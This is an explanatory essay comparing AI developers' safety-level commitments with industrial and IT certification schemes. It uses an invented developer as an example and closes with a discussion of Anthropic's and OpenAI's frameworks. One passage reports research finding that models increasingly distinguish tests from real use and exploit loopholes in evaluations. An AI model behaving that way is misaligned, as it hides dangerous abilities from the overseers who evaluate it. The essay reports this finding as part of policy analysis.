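# Committing to AI Safety Levels Before They Can Be Demonstrated

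## Targets, claims and certificates

AI safety levels are graded sets of requirements that AI developers use to match their precautions to the danger a model poses. A tiered framework is a document that sorts risks or safeguards into ordered levels, with separate requirements for each. The first AI companies to publish policies along these lines did so in late 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The practice then spread. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Some frameworks promise levels that the developer had not yet reached when it wrote them, and sometimes levels that nobody yet knew how to reach or test. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether developers should make such promises. Before taking up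 that disagreement, it helps to know what kind of statement a promised level is, because several kinds sound alike.

Northmere, an invented developer, trains large language models and wants to protect their weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so a theft undoes many of the other safeguards. One level in Northmere's framework reads "resists theft of model weights by organised criminals". It resembles SL3 on a real scale from RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation. The scale grades the security of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker that a system can withstand. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats".

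Northmere could make four statements about its level:

- "We aim to reach it by the end of next year."
- "We will not release a stronger model without it."
- "We meet it now."
- "An outside body has confirmed that we meet it."

These differ in what would make them false, who has to prove what, and how far a reader can rely on them, though a hurried reader might take any of them to mean that the weights are safe.

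### A target with a date

When Northmere names a date, it announces a target level. A target level is one that an organisation says it aims to reach, or must reach, whether or not it has done so. The achieved level is the one that an assessor finds when examining the current system. Engineers who secure factories and power plants already use both terms. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, a guide to a series of standards for industrial control systems, describes the target as the desired level of security, which the plant's owner chooses after assessing the risks.

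A statement of aim reports an intention. It is false if Northmere has no such intention when it makes the statement, and a total lack of money or staff for the work would be good evidence of that. Missing the deadline does not make the statement false, though Northmere would have to explain why it missed. Until the deadline, the burden of proof is mostly on doubters, who have to argue from indirect signs such as hiring and spending. After the deadline, the burden is on Northmere to show what level it achieved.

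A reader can therefore be sure of very little about Northmere's security. Northmere has committed to a standard and a deadline, and others can hold it to both. Some real developers openly acknowledge the limits of such commitments. For example, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets.

### A promise with a condition

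"We will not release a stronger model without it" is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model gains a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place. The definition in the Carnegie Endowment's primer on such commitments also includes delaying deployment, development or both if the developer needs time to put the safeguards in place.

That second half distinguishes a conditional promise from a dated target. Northmere can keep the conditional promise indefinitely without doing any security work, as long as it never releases a stronger model. It cannot meet the target this way, because the deadline at the end of next year applies whether or not it trains anything. Northmere might also miss the deadline by a year without breaking any conditional promise, if it had no stronger model to release in the meantime. So we cannot conclude from a missed target that a developer took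 a risk it had promised to avoid, or from a kept promise that the safeguard exists.

Northmere breaks the promise on the day it releases a stronger model from a system below the level. It then has to show either that it has reached the level or that the new model is not "stronger" in the relevant sense. The second defence is easy if the framework doesn't define "stronger". Serious versions of the promise therefore name a capability threshold, the point at which a model's dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The paper's notes describe that person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggest that a chance of success above 10 percent might count as substantial.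 The paper still doesn't define how much damage counts as catastrophic.

Northmere's wording also sets a condition only on release, which does little against theft because criminals can steal a model that the company has trained but never released. The Carnegie Endowment example addresses this by forbidding a developer even to store a model past the threshold until the developer can protect it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

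A reader can therefore rely on the promise only to bar one stated action, and only while the promise stands. How long it stands depends on who can change it. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the revision, objected that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The objection goes too far if it means that a revisable promise is worthless, since a developer that revises in public has to give reasons and take criticism. But the developer's power to change the promise does limit what it guarantees, and the wording of an if-then commitment tends to hide that limit.

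### Claims, certificates and who makes them

"We meet it now" is a conformance claim, an organisation's own statement that it currently meets a level. Northmere bears the burden of proof from the start, and the claim is false if the system falls short of any requirement of the level, however much work is under way. DfE's *Determine conformance*, the British education department's guidance on accessible websites, applies different standards to targets and claims. The department "aims to meet" Level AA of the international accessibility guidelines, but a service that states a conformance level must meet that level in full.

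Frequently nobody has checked such a claim, though readers often suppose that somebody has. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes those accessibility guidelines, lets website owners display a logo for the level they claim. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2 Level AAA Conformance* states that the consortium does not verify the claims and that the owners alone are responsible for them. A reader of an unchecked claim is relying on the claimant's honesty and competence, plus whatever evidence the claimant has published.

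Evidence about the security of model weights is hard to interpret even when a developer publishes it. A level is defined by what a system can "likely" thwart, so an occasional successful theft is compatible with meeting it. A year without a known theft also proves little, since thieves may not have tried or may have gone unnoticed. RAND therefore lists, for each level, the concrete measures that its experts judged to be the minimum. Those for SL3 include an insider threat programme, tight limits on the software through which staff reach the weights, and attack exercises by an elite external team. An assessor can check for these measures, but RAND presents its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and calls judging which real systems conform challenging and even controversial. Some of its experts wanted SL3 itself to be slightly higher, and others slightly lower.

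Standards bodies have a settled vocabulary for who does the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and sorts it by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment:

- First-party assessment is the work of the organisation that provides the thing. If Northmere hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, the result is still first-party.
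- Second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in it, such as a bank that inspects Northmere's security before buying access to its models. ISO/IEC also put consumer groups and some regulators here, because they represent users.
- Third-party assessment is the work of a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

An attestation is a formal statement that requirements are fulfilled. ISO/IEC calls a first-party attestation a declaration, and Northmere issues one when it formally claims to meet its level. A third-party attestation is a certification, in which an independent body assesses an organisation or product against set criteria and states that it meets them. ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains that external certification bodies issue certificates, not ISO itself. Another kind of body may vouch for the certifier's competence and impartiality,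 which is called accreditation.

Northmere's fourth statement, "an outside body has confirmed that we meet it", can go wrong in more ways than the bare claim. It is false if no such body made the finding, or if Northmere controlled the body. It misleads if the body examined something narrower than the statement implies, such as one data centre out of three. An honest assessment may also reach the wrong answer, so that the weights are still exposed despite the certificate. The certifier now has to justify the conclusion, using evidence that Northmere has to supply.

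A certificate gives the reader an independent judgement about a defined object at a defined time. ISO/IEC provide for repeated checks to keep it valid, and for suspending or withdrawing it when the holder no longer meets the requirements. The certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, and it would not cover a computing cluster that Northmere opens a month later unless the certifier had included that cluster.

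An outside body could not certify that Northmere has reached a level it has yet to reach, but it might be able to assess whether the target or the conditional promise is plausible. The closest standard term for this is validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful. An independent engineer might examine Northmere's budget, designs and schedule and find the plan plausible. That finding would be useful, but it would not show how secure the weights are today.

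### Levels for models that do not exist yet

Unlike most industries, AI developers often cannot write the test before they ask anyone to pass it, because they are planning safeguards for models that nobody has trained, against abilities that nobody has measured. The safeguards take so long to build that developers who wait for the model will have them too late. RAND argued in 2024 that sufficient security for weights would need investment starting immediately, but judged that its top level, SL5, was "currently not possible" to achieve. The first revision of a dedicated standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. General rules for certifying AI systems are also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) notes that nobody can assess an AI system's conformity with a property that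 cannot be put into specified requirements; ISO's page for the document lists it as a draft still under enquiry with members.

Testing the models themselves is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They say policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Developers face a similar dilemma when deciding what to promise. Outsiders also know little about what security levels developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were at about the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, but called this a personal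 estimate because none of the information was public.

One of two competing answers to the problem is that a developer should promise only what it can show. A safety level is useful to outsiders because they can rely on it, and they cannot rely on a level that nobody knows how to test. If the developer cannot reach the level, it will have to halt, break its promise or find reasons why the promise does not yet apply. Either of the last two would make its later promises less credible. Keeping the promise may also do harm if the developer guessed wrong about the danger. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, warns that binding commitments about the future can tie a company to measures that turn out not to be good for safety. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its framework.

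The other answer is to promise early, so that the work gets done. Strong safeguards need money, staff and cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a developer that waits until it can demonstrate a level may never assemble them. A public goal can act as a forcing function, making an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky objects to rigid promises that a company cannot achieve, but he defends this mechanism. He holds that it does not need ironclad commitments, because companies will work to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have themselves linked with safety. On this view, the first version of a promise will contain mistakes, and developers should publish it anyway and correct it as they learn. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) had already argued more generally that early release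 and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace.

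## How technical standards separate the level aimed at from the level achieved

Engineers outside AI also choose safety or security levels before anyone can check them, because the plant or product has not been built yet. Several technical standards therefore use different names for the level needed and the level measured. IEC 62443, a series on industrial control systems that Dragos explains in its guide, has the fullest set of names. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the series with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), and energy companies and factories use it.

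### Target, capability and achievement in IEC 62443

An owner who follows the series first divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection, and conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. ISA (2020) then requires the owner to assess the risk to each zone and conduit and set a target level for it, written SL-T. A chemical plant might set a high target for the controllers that stop a reactor from overheating and a low one for the screens that show production figures to visitors.

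Like RAND's scale for model weights, the scale grades security by the attacker that a system should withstand. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, sets out four levels:

- SL 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, such as an operator's error.
- SL 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources, general skills and little motivation.
- SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and motivation, and specific knowledge of industrial control systems.
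- SL 4 covers equally skilled attackers who have far more resources and are highly motivated.

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) places nation states at SL 4, including attackers who can develop exploits for flaws that nobody else has found.

A zone's level is a vector of seven numbers, one for each of the "foundational requirements" in the series: identification and authentication, use control (what a logged-in user may do), system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. IEC gives the example (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) for a zone where secrecy matters little, so the fourth number, for confidentiality, is low. If the level were a single number, the owner would have to meet the strictest level for all seven requirements. Braband points out that this can do harm, since encrypting all the data in a safety system may complicate testing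 and maintenance.

With four possible levels in each of seven positions, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 different vectors, and many pairs of them can't be ranked. For example, a zone at level 3 for integrity and level 1 for availability is neither above nor below a zone with those two levels swapped. Saying that a control system is "at SL 3" is therefore incomplete unless all seven levels are at least 3.

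The owner still has to decide which numbers to write down. A draft of the risk assessment part offered a formula as an example. The owner would score a threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores to get a risk R, and compute

SL-T = min{4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋}

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. An "unlikely" event (2) with a "major" impact (4) has a risk of 8, which makes the target SL 1. A "possible" event (3) with a "moderate" impact (3) has a risk of 9, and the target rises to SL 2. Braband, who works on railway signalling at Siemens, objected that the scores are only ranks. Nothing in the scale implies that an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2, so multiplying them produces false precision. The formula also yields one number where the series needs seven.

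*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) reports that the draft failed its vote and the drafters had to start again. Braband proposed starting every requirement at level 1, going through the threat scenarios one at a time, and raising only the levels that would bring an unacceptable scenario under control. If a scenario depended on weak authentication and loose user rights, the vector would become (2,2,1,1,1,1,1), and the analyst would then check all the scenarios again. According to Dragos, the current series leaves the exact method to the owner. Two careful owners could therefore set different targets for similar plants, and a plant can meet a target that was set too low and still be poorly protected.

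Suppliers use another kind of level, the capability level (SL-C), which is the highest level that a component or system can reach if it is configured and integrated correctly. A supplier can state it without knowing which plant will buy the component. IEC (2019) therefore limits the part of the series on system requirements to capability levels, excluding target and achieved levels. Formal certificates also apply mainly to what suppliers provide. The IEC's account of the certification scheme lists certificates for products, control systems, and suppliers' development and service processes. A plant built entirely from certified components could still be insecure if, for example, the installers left the factory passwords in place.

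The achieved level, SL-A, describes the system as installed, with all the conditions of the actual site. Dragos notes that assessors generally determine it once the system is in operation. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, a guide from a chip manufacturer, gives the test that the owner then applies:

SL-A ≥ SL-T

For vectors, this means each of the seven achieved numbers must equal or exceed the matching target, so a surplus in one cannot offset a shortfall in another. If the system fails the test, the owner adds compensating countermeasures, which are technical or procedural measures that substitute for a missing feature, and repeats the test until the system passes.

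### A plant that falls short on passwords

Suppose a water company sets the target (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) for the zone that controls its pumps. The operators use fifteen-year-old control panels that the company cannot afford to replace.

Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2* explains how the series grades password controls. A component that enforces password strength satisfies the requirement up to level 2. For level 3, it must also restrict how people generate their passwords and how long they keep them. Level 4 extends the lifetime limits to all users. The old panels reach only level 2 on this requirement because they enforce strong passwords but let operators keep them forever. A product's level for a group of requirements is the lowest result within the group, so the panels score 2 for authentication even if their other authentication features score higher.

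| Foundational requirement | Target | Capability | Achieved at first | Achieved after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Use control | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| System integrity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

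The zone fails because its achieved level in the first row is 2 and the target is 3. The extra level of confidentiality does not make up for this. For data flow, the equipment could have reached level 3, but the installers left a maintenance link more open than necessary. The result still meets the target of 2.

To close the gap, the company puts a login server in front of the panels to enforce the missing password rules, and disables direct logins at the panels. When it assesses the zone again, authentication reaches level 3 and the zone passes. The achieved level is now higher than the panels' capability, which is still 2. IEC considers this route especially important for existing plants, whose older equipment often cannot support the required features.

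How far the fix can be relied on depends on how well it is assessed. If one engineer can still log in directly at a panel with an old password, authentication remains at level 2. The company should also recheck availability, since operators who cannot reach the login server in an emergency may be unable to stop a pump. Unless the company brings in someone else, it decides for itself whether the substitute is good enough, so the achieved level is a conformance claim in the sense of the previous section.

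An achieved level can also decline while the target stays the same. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a guide for users of an industrial control platform, gives the example of a company that changes its rules for user accounts and forgets to delete the old ones. New attack methods can also lower the achieved level, even if nothing changes at the plant. The target also does not specify what engineers should build. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which concerns rules for admitting devices to a network, notes that a rule cannot be selected from a zone's security level alone.

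### Targets stated as probabilities

Safety engineers can often set a target that leaves less to judgement. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable systems that prevent accidents, such as a device that shuts off a boiler when the pressure is too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for the probability of a dangerous failure. One set of ranges applies to systems that act only occasionally, and another to systems that act often or continuously.

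| Level | Chance of failing when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown device may then fail in at most one of every 2,000 dangerous rises. That probability lies in the range for SIL 3, so SIL 3 is the target.

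The engineer can then estimate what a proposed design would achieve. Suppose the device develops a hidden dangerous fault once per million hours on average, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A fault that arises at a random time stays hidden, on average, for half the interval between tests. The chance that the device is broken when the boiler needs it is therefore about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or roughly 1 in 230, which meets only SIL 2. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 1 in 2,700, better than the 1 in 2,000 the owner needs.

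The owner could not claim SIL 3 from the calculation alone. IEC 61508 also sets conditions on redundancy and on how a company designs, checks and documents the system, because design mistakes do not cause failures at random. A software error that disables the device at a certain pressure will do so every time. So even in the scheme with the most exact targets, the evidence for software is largely about how people made it.

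Security engineers have mostly not adopted probabilities of this kind. According to Braband, this is because targeted attacks do not happen at random and the discovery of one new vulnerability can change the risk immediately, so past statistics are a poor guide. He finds no simple match between security levels and SILs, and considers it a mistake to calculate risk reduction for security the way safety engineers do. The same difficulty applies to RAND's levels for model weights, since thieves choose when and how to attack.

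### A level declared before the evaluation

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, requires a developer to state its aims before the evaluation in a document called a Security Target. The developer describes the product, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the security functions it provides. The developer also states how thorough the evaluation will be, usually by naming one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1 the evaluators mostly test whether the functions work as the developer describes, while at EAL7 the developer has to supply a formally verified design.

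An independent laboratory first checks whether the Security Target is complete and consistent. It then examines the product against that document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Unlike the other schemes, Common Criteria includes this early check of the target, so an evaluator can reject a vague or contradictory one before anyone spends months testing a product against it.

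Assurance levels are easy to misread because they measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how strong an attack it can withstand. When Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, the evaluation used requirements written for well-managed, non-hostile users. The certificate was accurate, but a company that connected the system to the open internet could learn little from it about the attackers it would face there.

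A developer whose product fails can repair it or revise the Security Target to declare less. The final version accompanies the certificate, and a reader who sees only that version may never learn that the developer first aimed higher. The water company in the example above could not hide a shortfall this way if it kept its original target on file. So it matters who keeps the record of a target and whether outsiders can see earlier versions.

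### Claims that begin with an admission

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set testable criteria at three levels without requiring outside assessment. A page meets Level A if it satisfies all the Level A criteria, Level AA if it also satisfies all the AA criteria, and Level AAA if it satisfies all three sets. The result applies to the whole page, so the owner cannot exclude a menu or video that fails.

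Website owners do not have to make a claim, but those who do must give the date, the version of the guidelines, the level, the pages covered, and the web technologies those pages rely on. Like the scope of a certificate, the date and the list of pages let a reader see whether the claim is out of date or covers only part of the site.

The guidelines also allow a "statement of partial conformance", which says that the page does not conform but would conform at a stated level if certain parts were removed or if assistive software supported the page's language. Those parts must come from sources outside the owner's control, such as readers' comments. An owner cannot use the statement for any other failure, such as not having written descriptions for its own photographs.

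The owner of a page with readers' comments may instead claim full conformance if they monitor the page and remove or repair faulty material within two business days. A statement of partial conformance has no deadline and could stay on a website for years.

W3C also advises against requiring Level AAA for entire sites, because some content cannot satisfy all its criteria. Level AAA is the top level of a mature scheme with published tests. An organisation that promised AAA for all its content might be unable to keep that promise, but it could find this out in advance by reading the criteria.

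### Conditional status for defence contractors

A firm that almost meets a level is a problem for its buyers. The US Department of Defense addressed this in its certification scheme for contractors that hold sensitive government information on their own computers. eCFR's *Part 170—Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets out three levels. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and a firm must meet them all. Level 2 has 110, and Level 3 adds another 24. For Level 2, a firm either assesses itself or hires an authorised outside assessor, depending on the contract.

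A firm being assessed for Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. It loses five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of its network or theft of the protected data, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. The total can fall below zero. To receive final status, the firm must meet every applicable requirement, although a requirement with a temporary deficiency can count as met if the firm is already correcting the deficiency under a documented plan.

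A firm that falls short can receive conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 points (80 percent) and lists its gaps in a "plan of action and milestones". Each listed gap must be worth only one point, except where a firm encrypts the data but its encryption lacks the required federal validation. Six requirements may not appear on the list at all, including a written security plan, escorts for visitors and logs of physical access.

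These restrictions matter more than the minimum score. The department gives firms time to fix minor gaps but not serious ones, even when the total score is high. A firm with 22 permissible one-point gaps scores 88 and can receive conditional status. A firm whose only gap is failing to limit access to authorised users scores 105 but receives no status, because that requirement is worth five points.

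The firm has 180 days from the date of its conditional status to close every gap on the list and pass a further assessment, which covers only those gaps. If it fails, the status expires. The firm then faces the usual remedies for breach of any contract it is working on, and cannot win new contracts that require the level until it obtains a new status. According to the Federal Register notice of the related purchasing rule, officials may award the firm a contract while its status is still conditional. The government thus accepts a known, limited risk during the 180 days in order to have more suppliers to choose from.

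Officials can see which status a supplier has. *Subpart 204.75* of the defence purchasing rules lists seven statuses, three of them conditional, and the name of each shows whether the firm assessed itself. Even a firm with final status needs a new Level 2 assessment every three years.

A senior official must also affirm that the firm has implemented the requirements for its status and will maintain them. The official does this when the firm receives conditional status, when it receives final status, after the assessment that closes the gaps, and every year after that. A false affirmation can expose the firm to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a firm that knowingly makes false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, which can cover signing without checking.

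The government already uses the False Claims Act against contractors over cybersecurity. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million to settle allegations under the act. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the department alleged that the companies lacked security plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments, but it did not point to any particular cyberattack or data breach. The alleged conduct ran from 2018 to 2024, before CMMC requirements entered contracts, so the case rested on older contractual duties. The settlement still shows that a contractor can pay heavily for misstating its security even when no one has proved that the weakness led to a theft.

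On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the phase of the scheme that would have made outside certification a regular condition of Level 2 contracts from November 10. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department blamed prohibitive costs and administrative burdens for driving innovative firms out of defence work. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company later told a congressional subcommittee that preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and making the necessary repairs would cost the company just under $200,000. A September memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment.

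Despite the suspension of CMMC Phase 2, contractors whose agreements already require them to protect defence information must still implement the same 110 requirements and assess their own compliance. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*, concludes that only how and when independent certification happens has changed. The department could withdraw one kind of proof without lowering the required level because the rules had kept the obligation to meet that level separate from the proof of having met it.

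Self-assessment is convenient for the department, but it weakens the deadline because the firm itself decides whether it has closed its gaps within 180 days. The government can still send its own assessors, whose findings override the firm's, and the firm could still face a fraud case. Both checks are less regular than a compulsory outside assessment.

Some contractors are seeking certificates anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors, in which 78.2 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from a third party. Another 21.9 percent had delayed certification or slowed their efforts. Redspin has a commercial interest in the first figure being high, and its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.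 Demands from the large companies that hire subcontractors probably explain part of the persistence, since only 23.3 percent of those surveyed were relaxing their own.

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the scheme to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A system can pass an assessment and become open to attack a month later, as in the example of the account that nobody deleted.

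### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most of these schemes specify a document for recording the target. The plant owner writes it in a requirements specification, the product developer in a Security Target, and the defence department in a contract. WCAG doesn't specify one, so a website owner has to record its target separately, as the British education department does. The schemes that allow gaps also require someone to record them, either in a list of deferred requirements or by admitting them on a web page.

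Fewer standards set a deadline for closing the gap. CMMC's conditional status expires after 180 days, and a website owner has two business days to repair a faulty comment. An industrial plant can rely on a compensating measure for decades, which is reasonable as long as the measure works and someone keeps checking it. But if a declared gap has neither a compensating measure nor an expiry date, nothing in the scheme prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

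An AI developer could copy much of this. Northmere, the fictional developer from the previous section, could publish its target for protecting model weights, list the measures it still lacks, and give itself 180 days to install them. For familiar measures, such as tighter limits on which software can access the weights, this method should work about as well as it does for a defence contractor. Like CMMC, Northmere could also treat some measures as too important to defer.

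The comparison weakens at the levels that AI developers find hardest. A defence contractor can score 88 out of 110 because there are 110 published requirements, each with published assessment procedures. Braband counts 41 requirements for SL 1 alone in the control systems standard. RAND's lists and the draft standards for AI systems are less settled. For a safeguard against a model's own misbehaviour, the developer may not know what the requirements should be, in which case it cannot tell what share of them it has met.

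Compensating measures raise a similar problem. The water company's login server is an acceptable substitute because engineers understand what limits on passwords are for and can check that the server enforces them. If Northmere could not build a promised safeguard against an ability that no model yet has, it would have little basis for judging whether another safeguard was equally good. Setting a deadline would not help either. Six months is a sensible time to install visitor logs, but nobody can say whether it is enough to solve an open research problem.

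People began using IEC 62443 before it was finished. The detailed requirements were already an international standard when the draft method for setting targets failed its vote, and ISA published the eventual risk assessment part only in 2020. In those years plant owners had a catalogue of requirements but no agreed way to choose a level from it. They could still pick a level by judgement and check whether they had reached it. An AI developer that has named a high level without settled requirements can also pick by judgement, but it has no agreed way to check whether it has reached that level, which limits the encouragement it might take from the early use of IEC 62443.

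## How AI developers' frameworks promise safeguards for future models

AI developers have no agreed list of requirements like the one plant owners use, so most of their frameworks set out a procedure based on if-then commitments. The developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer must have stronger safeguards ready or delay training or release. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

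Other companies soon promised to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's comparison of the resulting documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company could sign before it had chosen any thresholds or built any safeguards. The Seoul text therefore set a deadline for companies to produce a set of if-then commitments.

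Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR found that nine of the frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft included conditions for halting both deployment and development.

### One threshold, step by step

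Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the full procedure in detail. Anthropic has since replaced it with version 3, but the older design is still worth examining. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes similar reports on capabilities and safeguards.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, CBRN-3, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic compared what these people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. If the baseline had moved forward each year instead of staying at 2023, a series of small gains could have added up to a large one without any model crossing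 the threshold. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, 2021, for its biological threshold.

Anthropic began testing with a simple check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a full assessment. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms, so a fourfold increase equals the improvement from training with four times the computing power.

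A model that met either condition went through a full assessment. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways someone could cause harm with the model, test whether it had the necessary skills, and forecast whether further work might soon add them. The testers used versions without the usual safety training, since a thief or a determined user might get around it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the evidence was good enough.

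Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. The rule protects against weak tests, because a test that fails to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. The rule can also be burdensome, and Anthropic warned that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was near a threshold nor rule it out. OpenAI took its first steps on similar grounds in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity.

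Crossing the CBRN-3 threshold triggered the ASL-3 standards for deployment and security. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that the model's weights were highly protected against theft by most attackers. It would present the evidence in a Safeguards Report, and the same two executives would decide whether the evidence was sufficient and share their decision with the board.

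If the safeguards were not ready, the executives could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were quicker to put in place. For instance, Anthropic might block the model's answers on a dangerous subject or keep the weights on an isolated network. These measures resemble the compensating countermeasures used in industrial security. If interim measures were not enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or, if the concern was theft, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

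Meanwhile, the company would not train models as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security. Training could resume once that security was in place, even if the deployment safeguards were unfinished. Requiring only security at this stage makes sense for misuse, because a model in training can be stolen but customers cannot yet use it. It gives less protection against harm that a model itself might cause during training.

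### Promises with a part missing

Anthropic had written down the threshold, criteria and consequences for ASL-3, but much less about ASL-4. A model would cross the CBRN-4 threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, and said it would explain what those entailed "in a future update". It promised to specify the safeguards for any threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. To keep the promise about training, Anthropic would have to forecast what a model could do, because nobody can test a model before training has begun.

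OpenAI had no standard for its highest level, Critical, when it published version 2 of its framework in April 2025. For a model at that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Another passage required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so writing the standard would not be enough for work to resume. An advantage of OpenAI's approach is that work stops by default if nobody writes the standard. Anthropic had a general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but its detailed fallback steps covered only ASL-3.

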